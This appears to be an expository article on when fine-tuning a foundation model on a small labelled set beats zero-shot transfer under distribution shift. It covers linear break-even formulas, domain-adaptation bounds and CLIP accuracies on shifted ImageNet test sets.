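# When a model fine-tuned on a small dataset loses to zero-shot transfer under distribution shift, and when it wins

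## Zero-shot use, fine-tuning and distribution shift

A foundation model is a machine-learning model trained on large, varied data and meant for many tasks. Large language models are the best-known kind; others handle images, speech or time series. A team that wants to use one for its own task often has a few hundred labeled examples, such as customer messages sorted by topic or scans on which a radiologist has marked the bleeding. The team can use the model as it is (zero-shot transfer) or train it further on those examples (fine-tuning).

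Fine-tuning on enough examples usually beats zero-shot use when the model will later be used on similar data. Under distribution shift, when the data a model is used on differs from the data it was fitted to, the fine-tuned model sometimes does worse than the original and sometimes far better. Even without shift, the break-even size, the number of labels a trained model needs to match a zero-shot one, varies widely. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026), a trained classifier overtook a commercial zero-shot model after 100 to 250 labels on hate speech, but never clearly overtook it on one collection of user requests.

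### Three datasets

The choice between zero-shot use and fine-tuning involves three datasets. The pretraining data are what the developer used to train the broad model. The labelled set is the small, task-specific collection the team can fit the model to. The test data are the inputs the model receives in use, or a sample an evaluator chooses to represent them. *LEVI* (Roh, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sets up the problem in these terms and follows the usual convention of calling accuracy in-distribution when the test data are drawn like the labelled set and out-of-distribution when they are drawn differently.

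That convention is defined relative to the labelled set and leaves out the pretraining data. "In-domain" usually means close to the labelled set, which may not resemble the test data, and "out-of-distribution" data may be common in the broad model's pretraining data. Roh and colleagues give a toy example in which most ducks in the labelled set are white, so a model fitted to it relies on whiteness. A brown duck is then out-of-distribution, although the training data of a model pretrained on web photographs very likely included many. The pretrained model has a different weakness, since it relies partly on backgrounds such as ponds, which other animals share. Fine-tuning can leave a model with both faults, because training on examples that lack a feature gives no reason to change the weight on it. In experiments on film and product recommendation, Roh and colleagues found that a fine-tuned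 language model did worse on shifted data than both the untouched model and a model trained from scratch on the labelled set alone.

Zero-shot accuracy depends on how well the pretraining data represent the inputs and labels of the test data. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports that CLIP, OpenAI's image-and-text model, classified only 88% of handwritten digits correctly, worse than a simple regression on the raw pixels, and that a search of its pretraining data found almost no similar images. The gain from fine-tuning depends instead on how close the labelled set is to the test data. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained 400-million-parameter models on about 29,000 labelled prompts to flag unsafe requests to chatbots. On held-out prompts from the same collection, every trained model beat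 an 8-billion-parameter model that was only prompted. On artificial "jailbreak" prompts, which disguise a harmful request, the trained models trailed it by 8 to 23 percentage points. They also flagged 27–66% of harmless prompts that look harmful, against 2–3% for the larger model. Scores on the held-out prompts did not predict this reversal. Fitting to the labels may not fully explain it, because the larger model has twenty times as many parameters.

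A team can inspect its labelled set but seldom the pretraining data, so its coverage is hard to judge. A good benchmark score is not enough to establish coverage. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a model can look robust because the benchmark resembles its pretraining data.

### Ways of using the labels

Several methods fall between using a model zero-shot and fine-tuning all of it, and they differ in how much of the model they change.

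Zero-shot transfer does not update the model's weights, the numbers it learned in pretraining, on labelled examples of the task. The user supplies a written instruction or a list of class names. In-context learning also leaves the weights unchanged, but the user puts some labelled examples in the prompt before the new case. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as fitted into that model's prompt. The examples affect only the answer to that prompt. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, review a benchmark on which fine-tuning with the full labelled set gave better in-distribution results and in-context learning gave better out-of-distribution results. They also cite evidence that in-context learning does worse when the examples in the prompt differ from the test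 data, so it only partly avoids the problem of shift.

A linear probe uses the labels only to fit a new output layer on a frozen pretrained network. The network turns each input x into a list of numbers φ(x), its features, and the probe computes the class scores Vφ(x) + b, where V and b are learned from the labels. Some teams use a slightly larger head. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026), for example, compares zero-shot classification with a two-layer head on a frozen image encoder. Because probes have few parameters, they can be trained on little data if the data match the test distribution. In an experiment with the language model GPT-2, *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift* (2023) found that fine-tuning on shifted text gave worse predictions than a linear probe trained on only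 1.5% as much text from the test distribution.

Full fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights θ₀ and adjusts all of them to reduce the average error on the n labelled examples,

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f_θ(xᵢ) is the model's prediction for example i, yᵢ is its label, and ℓ measures how far apart they are. Nothing in this formula refers to the pretraining data or to the test data. Whatever the model keeps of its earlier abilities, it keeps because training started at θ₀ and stopped before moving far.

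Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that trains fewer parameters. It freezes a pretrained weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + sBA, where s is a fixed scaling factor. A 1,024 by 1,024 W has about 1.05 million weights. With a rank of 16, B is 1,024 by 16 and A is 16 by 1,024, so together they have 32,768 weights, a thirty-second as many as W. B starts at zero, so the layer's output is unchanged when training begins. Alderete and colleagues' adapters had about 8 million parameters in a model of 400 million.

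*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites experiments in which models fine-tuned with LoRA stayed closer to their pretrained knowledge, as one might expect from such a restricted update, while full fine-tuning fitted the new data more closely. Differences in accuracy can depend on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Alderete and colleagues found that full fine-tuning was 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate than LoRA in-distribution at conventional learning rates. When they used the same search to choose both methods' learning rates on one of their two architectures, the gap closed.

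### Kinds of shift

A dataset of inputs x and labels y follows a joint distribution P(x, y), which can be written as P(x)P(y | x) or P(y)P(x | y). In each standard kind of shift, one factor changes while the other stays fixed.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the labelling rule P(y | x) stays the same. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and tested on cartoons of them. A cartoon cat is still a cat, but it looks unlike any of the training photographs.

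In label shift, the frequencies of the labels change but the inputs within each class look the same. Iqbal and colleagues describe a bank that sorts customer messages by topic. Normally 10% of messages are complaints, but after a service outage 40% are. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a message is a complaint rise by a factor of (0.4/0.6)/(0.1/0.9) = 6, so an ambiguous message that should have been given a 50% probability of being a complaint before the outage should be given about 86% after it. A clear-cut complaint needs no such correction, so label shift does the most harm on borderline cases and to any rule that sends low-confidence messages to a human.

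In the third kind, concept shift, the labelling rule changes, so the same input should now receive a different label. The textbook's example is the name for a soft drink, which varies across the United States. A system that learned one region's word for the drink in a picture gives the wrong answer in a region that uses another word.

A change of labelling rule is the hardest to detect. If every cat were now labelled "dog" and every dog "cat", the images would stay the same, so no amount of unlabelled test data could reveal the switch. No method can learn to withstand shift without some assumption about how the old and new distributions relate. A team can use unlabelled data to detect a change in the inputs and, under the right assumptions, to estimate new label frequencies, but it needs labels or a written description of the rule to learn a new one.

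The labelled set can therefore be essential in one project and misleading in another. A bank may define a complaint in a way no broad model would guess, and a few hundred labels then teach the model that definition. If the labels come from another bank with its own definition, fine-tuning on them teaches the model the wrong rule. Most real shifts also mix the three kinds. A new scanner changes how the images look, and the hospital that bought it may also see sicker patients and record diagnoses differently.

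### Why validation misses the shift

Teams usually choose between models by validation. They hold back part of the labelled set, fit each model on the rest, and measure its error on the part held back. This guards against overfitting, in which a flexible model memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. When the labelled set is small, a single split wastes data and gives a noisy estimate of the error, so teams use cross-validation. They divide the set into K parts, often five or ten, fit the model K times with a different part held back each time, and average the K scores.

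All K parts come from the same collection. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) explains that a random split gives training and validation examples the same distribution, so there is no shift between them. Collecting more data from the same source makes the accuracy estimate more precise, but the estimate still doesn't account for shift. The textbook chapter describes a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so the start-up compared patients' samples with samples from university students. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet, and any random split of those samples would have shown high accuracy.

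Cross-validation on the labelled set tends to overstate the advantage of fine-tuning over zero-shot use on the test data. Let R_lab(f) be the expected error of model f on data like the labelled set, and R_test(f) its expected error on the test data. The team wants to know whether fine-tuning lowers R_test, but cross-validation estimates whether it lowers R_lab, which the fine-tuned model was trained to reduce and the zero-shot model was not. Features that predict the label only within the labelled set make this bias worse. They can be more predictive there than the features that hold everywhere, and validation on the same distribution then favours models that use them. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) makes this point about concept shift in particular.

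A partial remedy under covariate shift is to weight each validation example by how common inputs like it are in the test data relative to the labelled data, w(x) = P_test(x)/P_lab(x). *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) notes in its review of model selection that the weighted error approaches the true test error as the sample grows. The method needs unlabelled test inputs and a labelled set with at least some examples of every kind of case in the test data. Dockès and colleagues observe that if a heart-failure dataset contains only men, weighting cannot make up for the missing women.

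A team can also hold out whole groups, such as one hospital, one device or the latest year, instead of random examples. In *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks built around real shifts, models selected using validation data from new domains did at least as well on shifted test data as models selected by in-distribution validation. An earlier study of the DomainBed benchmark had found the opposite. *WILDS* suggests the findings may conflict because DomainBed has few domains and they differ greatly from one another, as cartoons do from photographs. How much a held-out group helps depends on how closely its shift resembles the one the model will face.

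### What "zero-shot" refers to

Researchers use "zero-shot" for several different comparisons, and a result about one may not apply to another. In older computer-vision work, the term meant recognising classes of object that were absent from training. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, which introduced CLIP, extended it to unseen datasets. In this broader sense, a zero-shot model is a text-prompted classifier. It turns the image and each class name into lists of numbers, measures how closely the image matches each name, and picks the best match. The user needs no labelled images, but the developers may have used many. CLIP's team acknowledged that they repeatedly checked its performance on full validation sets, often with thousands of examples, while building it.

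In work on language models, "zero-shot transfer" has sometimes also included in-context learning, because the model's weights don't change. The GPT-3 paper called that usage ambiguous and used "zero-shot" only for prompts with an instruction and no worked examples.

A zero-shot forecaster is not trained on the series it has to extend, but it receives that series' past values as input, much as a language model receives examples in a prompt. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, write that these forecasters transfer to new series, whereas language models transfer to new kinds of task. They also traced the datasets behind 22 forecasting models and found that only 6% of 401 datasets had never appeared in any model's pretraining or fine-tuning data. A "zero-shot" forecasting score may therefore be measured on series that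 the model, or another model it is compared with, has already trained on.

Medical researchers often use "zero-shot" more narrowly, to describe a specialist model moved to a new site unchanged. *Analogical Reasoning as a Doctor* (2026) applies the term to an endoscopy model that classified images from new sites into four disease categories it had already learned, which is almost the reverse of the older meaning. In this usage, the zero-shot model has already trained on labels for the same task, so comparing it with a fine-tuned model means comparing training on labels from elsewhere with training on labels from the new site.

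Gao, Hart and Sullivan (2026), in *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model*, compared fine-tuning with zero-shot transfer on a small scale. They trained a small network to measure fetal head circumference on hospital ultrasound images, then applied it to images from a cheap handheld probe. The average error rose from 2.3 mm to 16.1 mm, though part of the rise came from the reference, a hospital measurement made on different equipment. Fine-tuning on two handheld images made the network significantly worse, and fine-tuning on more, up to 27, did not significantly improve it. The analysis included only 18 patients, so it could have missed a modest gain. The best estimate was an improvement of 1.4 mm at 16 images, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 3.25 mm.

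Results for larger medical models are mixed. In *3D Foundation Model for Generalizable Disease Detection in Head Computed Tomography* (2025), a model fine-tuned at one hospital system was tested on another collection of scans and beat a model fine-tuned on 1,120 scans from that collection. The local labels matched the test data, but there were too few of them, especially for two rarer kinds of bleeding. In *PULSE-ICU* (2025), by contrast, a model of intensive-care records improved rapidly at new sites when given even small amounts of local labelled data.

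## The statistical argument and its break-even point

The zero-shot model does not use the labelled set, so its error on the test data depends on how well it already fits the task and stays the same however many labels a team collects. The fitted model's error has two parts. Sampling error comes from learning from only n noisy examples, and it shrinks as n grows. Shift error comes from the difference between the labelled set and the test data, and more examples from the same source do not reduce it. The fitted model wins once the sum of these two errors falls below the zero-shot model's error. If the shift error alone is larger than the zero-shot model's error, the fitted model cannot win, however large n is.

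### A linear example

In linear regression, the break-even point has an exact formula. Suppose each input x is a list of d = 50 independent, normally distributed numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. A model is a list of 50 weights w and predicts the weighted sum xᵀw. In the test data, the true value is y = xᵀw_test + ε, where the noise ε has variance 1. The labelled set has the same input distribution but a different labelling rule, y = xᵀw_lab + ε. Pretraining fixes the zero-shot model's weights, w₀.

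No model can predict the noise, so the quantity to compare is the excess error, the mean squared error above the noise variance. With these inputs, a model with weights w has a test excess error of ‖w − w_test‖², the squared distance between its weights and the best ones. Two such distances describe the problem:

b² = ‖w₀ − w_test‖² and δ² = ‖w_lab − w_test‖².

The first is the zero-shot model's excess error, which is 0.25 in this example. The second is the shift error.

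Least squares chooses the weights with the smallest total squared error on the labelled set. On average it finds w_lab, but the noise in any one sample pushes it off target. *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) gives a short proof that, for Gaussian inputs and n > d + 1, the resulting excess error averages σ²d/(n − d − 1), where σ² is the noise variance. The sampling noise has no preferred direction, so its contribution simply adds to the shift error. With σ² = 1, the fitted model's expected excess error on the test data is

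δ² + d/(n − d − 1).

Setting this equal to b² and solving for n gives the break-even size:

n* = d + 1 + d/(b² − δ²).

If the labelled set matches the test data (δ² = 0), then n* = 51 + 50/0.25 = 251 examples. If δ² = 0.15, then n* = 51 + 50/0.10 = 551. The break-even size rises steeply as δ² nears b², reaching 1,051 at δ² = 0.20 and 5,051 at δ² = 0.24. If δ² is 0.25 or more, no number of labels is enough for the fine-tuned model to break even.

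| Labelled examples | Sampling error | Fitted model, δ² = 0 | Fitted model, δ² = 0.15 | Fitted model, δ² = 0.25 | Zero-shot model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 251 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 551 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1,051 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 5,051 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

A method that uses only the labels can't do much better than least squares. *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (2019) shows that the least-squares error is the minimax risk, the lowest worst-case error that any method can guarantee without assumptions about the true weights. It also shows that Gaussian inputs are almost the easiest case. To do better, a method needs outside information about the weights, and the broad model is one source.

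Covariate shift can raise the break-even size without adding a permanent error. Suppose the labelled set and the test data share the same true weights, but half of the 50 input features have only a tenth of their test variance in the labelled set. The labels then give little information about those 25 weights. The sampling error becomes (25 + 25 × 10)/(n − 51) = 275/(n − 51), and the break-even size rises from 251 to 1,151. Enough labels still overcome this shift because the linear model is correct everywhere. If the true relationship were curved, the best straight-line fit would depend on where the inputs lie, and covariate shift would also produce a permanent error like δ².

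### Validation in the same example

Validation on the labelled set measures distance from w_lab instead of w_test. Suppose again that δ² = 0.15 and n = 551, and that the vectors w₀ − w_test and w_lab − w_test are perpendicular. Unrelated vectors in 50 dimensions are usually close to perpendicular. By Pythagoras, the zero-shot model's squared distance from w_lab is 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40. The fitted model's squared distance from w_lab is 0.10, which is just its sampling error. The fitted model therefore has a quarter of the zero-shot model's excess error on the validation data, although both have an excess error of 0.25 on the test data.

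The validation scores cross when d/(n − d − 1) = b² + δ², which here happens at 176 labels. A team that switched to the fitted model at that point would get worse test predictions than with the zero-shot model until it had 551 labels. A larger shift makes the mistake worse, because it raises the zero-shot model's validation error and leaves the fitted model's unchanged. With δ² = 0.25, the fitted model has the lower validation error from 151 labels onwards, but its test error stays higher than the zero-shot model's however many labels there are.

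Validation can also err in the zero-shot model's favour. If the pretraining data and the labelled set share a bias, w₀ and w_lab may be wrong in the same way. With δ² = 0.15 and the two errors pointing in exactly the same direction, the zero-shot model's excess error on validation data is only 0.013. It would then score better on validation until the team had about 4,000 labels, long after the true break-even at 551.

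A team can also combine the two models by averaging their weights equally. The average's error vector is half the sum of the two models' error vectors. When those vectors are at right angles, the squared error of the average is (0.25 + 0.15 + 0.10)/4 = 0.125, half that of either model alone. If w₀ and w_lab are wrong in the same direction, it is 0.22. Weight averaging also works on neural networks such as CLIP, although their errors are not guaranteed to be unrelated.

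### The domain-adaptation bound

The linear example assumes that b² and δ² are known. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, looked for a guarantee that relies on quantities a team could mostly measure. They consider a classifier h, chosen from some class H, that learns from plentiful labelled data in a source domain and then has to work in a target domain. Their bound on its error is

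ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + λ.

- ε_T(h) is the share of target examples that h gets wrong.
- ε_S(h) is the share of source examples that h gets wrong.
- d_HΔH(S, T) measures how different the two sets of inputs look to classifiers in H. For any two classifiers in H, compare how often they disagree on source inputs with how often they disagree on target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest such difference over all pairs. Estimating it takes no labels.
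- λ is the smallest total error, source plus target, that any single classifier in H can achieve. It is large when the two domains need different labelling rules.

The bound applies to both options, with the pretraining data as the source for a zero-shot model and the labelled set as the source for a model trained only on that set. Fitting to the labels lowers ε_S but does not reduce the divergence or λ, which together correspond to δ² in the linear example.

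The version of the bound for real samples adds a penalty for estimating the divergence, and this penalty alone can make the bound numerically useless. It equals 4√((2V log 2m′ + log(2/η))/m′), where m′ is the number of unlabelled examples from each domain, 1 − η is the probability with which the bound holds, and V is the VC dimension, which measures the flexibility of the class H. In Ben-David and colleagues' experiments on product reviews, V was 1,601 and each domain had at least 5,000 unlabelled reviews. With 5,000, the penalty is about 9.7, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. They acknowledged that they had far too little data for the bound to give meaningful numbers. They tested only whether it had the right shape, and found that more distant source domains did produce higher target error.

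A different difficulty is that estimating λ requires labelled target data, and a team with enough of it would have little need for a source classifier. Ben-David and colleagues assumed that λ was negligible for reviews, since "excellent" is praise whether the product is a book or a toaster. A team cannot make that assumption if its labelling rule may have changed.

Reducing the divergence does not reliably help either. Some methods train a network to produce features from which a second network cannot tell the domains apart. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that this can discard information the labels depend on, so the divergence falls while λ rises. No method can make up for inputs that occur in the target but never in the source. The same book proves that two target problems can agree on everything in the source and have opposite labels on those inputs, so a method that learns only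 from the source must fail on at least one.

Even a tight upper bound on error would not be enough to choose between the models, because the model with the smaller bound may still have the higher error. Predicting the break-even dataset size would take accurate estimates of both models' actual errors.

### Mixing source and target examples

Ben-David and colleagues also asked how to combine many source labels with a few target labels. They studied classifiers that minimise a weighted training error, α times the error on the target sample plus 1 − α times the error on the source sample. Raising α reduces the influence of the less relevant source data but makes the classifier depend more on a small sample. If the domains are identical, weighting every example equally is best. Otherwise, the α that minimises their bound depends on both sample sizes and on A, which is roughly half the divergence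 plus λ.

The bound has a sharp threshold at V/A² target examples. At or above it, the best α is 1, and even unlimited source data should get no weight. With V = 1,601 and A = 0.715, values chosen to resemble the review data, the threshold is about 3,130. This figure comes from a simplified bound, so it illustrates the threshold's structure better than it predicts a sample size. The linear formula has the same structure: when δ² = 0, the number of labels needed beyond d + 1 is d/b², the model's flexibility divided by a squared distance.

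In experiments with clothing reviews as the target, test error fell slightly and then rose slightly as α increased from 0 to 1. With more target labels, the lowest error occurred at an α closer to 1. The α that minimised the approximate bound also gave low test error, so the bound was useful for choosing α even though its value was meaningless as an error rate.

### When target labels are worth more than source data

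The divergence can be too pessimistic because it is symmetric and considers classifiers that no sensible method would choose. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, replaced it with a measure of how errors carry over from source to target. Let E_S(h) and E_T(h) be a classifier's excess errors in the two domains, measured against the best classifier in the class. The transfer exponent is the smallest ρ for which some constant C satisfies

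E_T(h) ≤ (C · E_S(h))^(1/ρ)

for every classifier h in the class. Take C = 1 and a classifier with a source excess error of 0.01. If ρ = 1, its target excess error is at most 0.01. If ρ = 2, it can be as high as 0.1.

A large ρ arises when the source has few examples near the boundary between classes. Suppose the task is to find a cut-off on a line, and the density of source inputs is proportional to their distance from the true cut-off. If target inputs are spread evenly, a slightly misplaced cut-off causes very few errors on the source but many more on the target, and ρ = 2. Transfer in the opposite direction is easier, with an exponent of 1. A symmetric measure of distance between the distributions cannot express this difference.

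Up to constants and logarithms, the best guaranteed error with n_S source labels and n_T target labels is the smaller of the error from the source alone and the error from the target alone. If the labels in both domains are equally noisy, n_S source labels are worth about n_S^(1/ρ) target labels. A million source labels are worth about 1,000 target labels when ρ = 2, and about 100 when ρ = 3. If a team has more target labels than that, they matter more than the source labels. If the source examples cluster near the boundary or have cleaner labels, as laboratory data might, ρ can fall below 1, and each source label is then worth more than a target label.

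These rates assume that one classifier is best in both domains, so unlimited source data would eventually remove all the excess error. If the best source classifier is not the best target classifier, the source-only error has a floor, like b² in the linear example. For that case, Hanneke and Kpotufe analyse a rule that keeps the source classifier unless it does worse on the target sample than the target-trained one by more than chance would explain. This rule does nearly as well as the better of the two classifiers. Choosing whichever scores higher on held-out target examples has a weaker guarantee, because the uncertainty in that comparison shrinks only as 1/√n_T. With few target labels, that method can discard an excellent source classifier.

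In all these results, the target labels come from the test distribution (δ² = 0). If the labelled set comes from a shifted distribution, it is a second source, and the guarantees for target labels do not apply to it.

In *Help Me Help You* (2024, revised October 2026), Hanneke and Kpotufe asked when the two datasets together can do better than the better one alone. In what they call the weak regime, combining them does not improve the rate at which error falls. Linear regression with squared error always belongs to this regime. Averaging the weights in the example above halved the error, but that is a constant factor and does not change the rate. In the strong regime, the two datasets supply different information. Several classifiers may do equally well on the source, some by relying on the backgrounds of photographs. A few target labels can rule those out, and the large source sample then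 makes it possible to choose accurately among the rest. This is the most favourable case for a small labelled set, because the labels only have to rule out bad classifiers, not teach the whole task.

The 2024 paper also covers a procedure similar to fine-tuning that trains on the source and then adjusts on the target. This procedure is optimal in the weak regime if the two domains share a best predictor. Otherwise, it can lead to negative transfer, where using the source gives a worse result than ignoring it.

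### Starting from the broad model

The least-squares model in the example learns its weights from scratch, whereas fine-tuning starts from w₀. If there are more examples than weights and training runs to completion, the starting point does not affect the result, because least squares has a single solution and gradient descent reaches it from any start. In that case, the formula for n* applies to fine-tuning unchanged.

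With fewer examples than weights, which is usual for neural networks, many solutions fit the labels perfectly and gradient descent finds the one closest to w₀. Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, show what this does. The model takes its weights from the labels in the directions that the labelled inputs span and keeps its pretrained weights in all the others. Ghane, Akhtiamov and Hassibi (2024), in *Universality in Transfer Learning for Linear Models*, calculated the resulting error for large models. When the labelled set matches the test data and all input directions vary equally, it is

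(1 − n/d)b² + σ²n/(d − n).

Fitting the n labels perfectly removes a share n/d of the pretrained model's error but adds error from label noise. If the noise variance σ² is at least b², fitting them does not lower the excess error for any n below d. In the worked example, σ² = 1 and b² = 0.25, so fitting 25 labels perfectly would raise the excess error from 0.25 to about 1.1.

Fine-tuning can gain more when the broad model is worse. With b² = 4, fitting 25 labels lowers the error from 4 to 3, the lowest this method can reach with fewer labels than weights. With 40 labels the error rises to 4.8, because fitting nearly as many noisy labels as there are weights requires large changes to the weights. A fine-tuned model can therefore win with few labels, lose with more, and win again once there are many more labels than weights, in which case there is no single break-even size.

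Regularisation has a much larger effect. It keeps the fitted weights close to w₀, for example by penalising distance from w₀ or stopping training early. A simple version blends the two models, with weight a on the least-squares weights and 1 − a on w₀. The sampling error is v = d/(n − d − 1). If δ² = 0, the best blend has a = b²/(b² + v) and an excess error of b²v/(b² + v), which is lower than either model's. With 101 labels, least squares alone has an error of 1.00 and the zero-shot model 0.25, but a blend with a = 0.2 has 0.20. The break-even point at 251 labels disappears, because moving slightly from w₀ towards the least-squares weights already reduces the error.

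Under shift, the team has to choose a by validation on the labelled set. Let s = ‖w₀ − w_lab‖². The value that minimises the expected validation error is a = s/(s + v), and the blend's excess error on the test data is then

b² − a(b² − δ²).

If δ² is smaller than b², the blend beats the zero-shot model at every sample size above d + 1. If δ² is larger, the blend loses at every size, and more labels make it worse by raising a. Regularisation can therefore remove the sample-size condition but not the condition on shift. At n = 551 and δ² = 0.15, with the offsets at right angles, validation chooses a = 0.8 and the blend scores 0.17. This beats both original models but not their equal average, which scores 0.125, because choosing a by validation gives the labels too much weight.

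An older result from statistics supports the same conclusion. *Data enriched linear regression* (Chen, Owen and Shi, 2013) combined a small, relevant dataset with a larger, biased one by penalising differences between the two models' predictions. It showed that, for models with at least five coefficients and a modest number of spare observations, using only the small dataset is inadmissible, meaning that another method is never worse on average and sometimes better, however biased the larger dataset is. The gain is large when the bias is small but almost vanishes as the bias grows. A poorly designed transfer method can still lose to a good model trained from scratch, as *Transfer Learning of Linear Regression with Multiple Pretrained Models* (2026) shows for linear models that start from poor pretrained ones.

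Experiments also show that the form of the fitted model matters. *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* (2025) tried to improve a language model's zero-shot predictions with labelled data. Feeding the prediction into a new model alongside 3,072 text features gave larger errors than the raw prediction until about 3,000 labels were available. A model that started from the zero-shot prediction and learned only a correction reduced the variance of the errors by 8.6%. Another model, which used the prediction and only 64 summary features, reduced it by 12.4% with 1,175 labels. *LLM-Inspired Pretrain-Then-Finetune for Small-Data, Large-Scale Optimization* (2026) simulated a case with no shift between the fine-tuning and test data, and fine-tuned models beat the pretrained ones at every size tested, from 10 problem instances to 700.

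Methods that leave most or all of the weights frozen have break-even points too. A linear probe needs few labels, but it cannot express any part of the task that its features miss. *Features are fate* (2024) calculates when a model trained from scratch overtakes a probe in a linear setting. If the model is large and there are more examples than input dimensions, it overtakes the probe when n exceeds d + dσ²/f, where f is the error from the part of the task that the features miss. This is the formula for n* with f in place of b². For in-context learning, *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (2026) analyses a simplified attention model on noiseless linear tasks. The model predicts worse with 1 to d − 2 examples in the prompt than with none.

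For a real network, d in the formula for n* is closer to the number of directions in which the labels move the model's predictions than to the number of weights. If d were the number of weights, a model with 400 million parameters would need more than 400 million labels, yet classifiers often overtake zero-shot models with a few hundred. The number of directions depends on the features, the regularisation and how long training lasts, so it can't be determined from the architecture alone. The formula explains why break-even sizes differ so much between tasks, but a team has to measure the break-even size for its own task.

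### Estimating the zero-shot error

Fitting can help only if δ² is smaller than b², but neither can be estimated from the labelled set. With enough labels, one can estimate only the distance between w₀ and w_lab. In the orthogonal example, b² is 0.25 and δ² is 0.15, so the squared distance is 0.40 and fitting eventually wins. If the two values were swapped, the squared distance would still be 0.40 and the labelled set would look the same, but fitting would never win.

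Only labels from the test distribution can separate these cases, and the number required depends on how close the models are. With 5,051 matching training labels, the fitted model has an excess error of 0.01 and the zero-shot model 0.25, and about 80 labelled test examples make that difference twice its standard error. With 1,051 training labels and δ² = 0.15, the errors are 0.20 and 0.25, and reaching the same ratio takes about 3,200 test examples. A team with that many could instead train on them and reduce its excess error to about 0.016. A small test sample is therefore enough to reveal a large mistake in choosing between the models, and when it cannot separate them, the choice matters less.

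## CLIP on ImageNet and its shifted test sets

ImageNet's standard training set has about 1.28 million images, each labelled with one of 1,000 classes. Researchers have built other test sets that reuse its classes with different kinds of image, to measure how accurate a model trained on ImageNet is under distribution shift. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet makes it much more accurate on ImageNet photographs but, on average, less accurate on the shifted images.

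### How CLIP turns text into a classifier

CLIP consists of an image encoder g and a text encoder h. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million image-text pairs from the web, in batches of 32,768 pairs. The encoders turned each image and text into a vector, and training made each image's vector more similar to its own text's vector and less similar to the vectors of the other texts in the batch.

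To build a classifier, the user writes a caption s_k for each class k, such as "a photo of a lemon". CLIP then gives image x the probability

p(k | x) = exp(g(x)·h(s_k)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(g(x)·h(sⱼ)/τ)

of belonging to class k. The vectors all have length 1, and τ is a scaling constant learned in pretraining. This has the same form as a linear probe without the bias term, except that the text encoder supplies the weights that a probe would learn from labelled images. Fine-tuning can therefore start from a classifier that already works.

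The wording of the captions affects accuracy. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* notes that class names alone can be ambiguous. ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds, and a "boxer" in a dataset of pets is a dog. Putting each name into the template "A photo of a {label}." raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging the text vectors from 80 templates added another 3.5. The best CLIP model reached 76.2%, the same as the original ResNet-50, a standard image network trained on all the ImageNet labels.

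### The five test sets

Most studies of CLIP under shift use the same five test sets:

- **ImageNet-V2** reproduces the ImageNet test set with new photographs, gathered about a decade later through a slightly different crowdsourcing process.
- **ImageNet-R** contains renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, such as paintings, cartoons, graffiti and sculptures.
- **ImageNet-Sketch** contains about 50,000 black-and-white sketches.
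- **ObjectNet** contains photographs of objects against varied backgrounds, rotated and seen from unusual viewpoints. It shares 113 classes with ImageNet.
- **ImageNet-A** contains natural photographs from 200 classes, all of which a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had misclassified.

These are mainly covariate shifts. ImageNet-A is unusual because it was built from images that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so any model that makes the same mistakes will do badly on it.

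### Accuracy before and after fine-tuning

*Efficient and Versatile Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-shot Models* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) lists the following accuracies for CLIP ViT-B/16, a mid-sized version whose image encoder has about 86 million weights.

| Test set | Zero-shot (%) | Fine-tuned on ImageNet (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.3 | 80.7 | +12.4 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 61.9 | 70.4 | +8.5 |
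| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.3 | 45.1 | −3.2 |
| ObjectNet | 54.0 | 49.1 | −4.9 |
| ImageNet-R | 77.6 | 64.0 | −13.6 |
| ImageNet-A | 50.1 | 35.2 | −14.9 |
| Average of the five shifted sets | 58.4 | 52.8 | −5.6 |

The average hides a large gain on ImageNet-V2, the set closest to ImageNet. A team should fine-tune if it expects its future images to differ from its labelled set only as much as V2 differs from ImageNet, but not, at least with this recipe, if it expects drawings or unusual photographs. The labelled set has more than a million images, so sampling error can explain little of the loss, and most of it is shift error.

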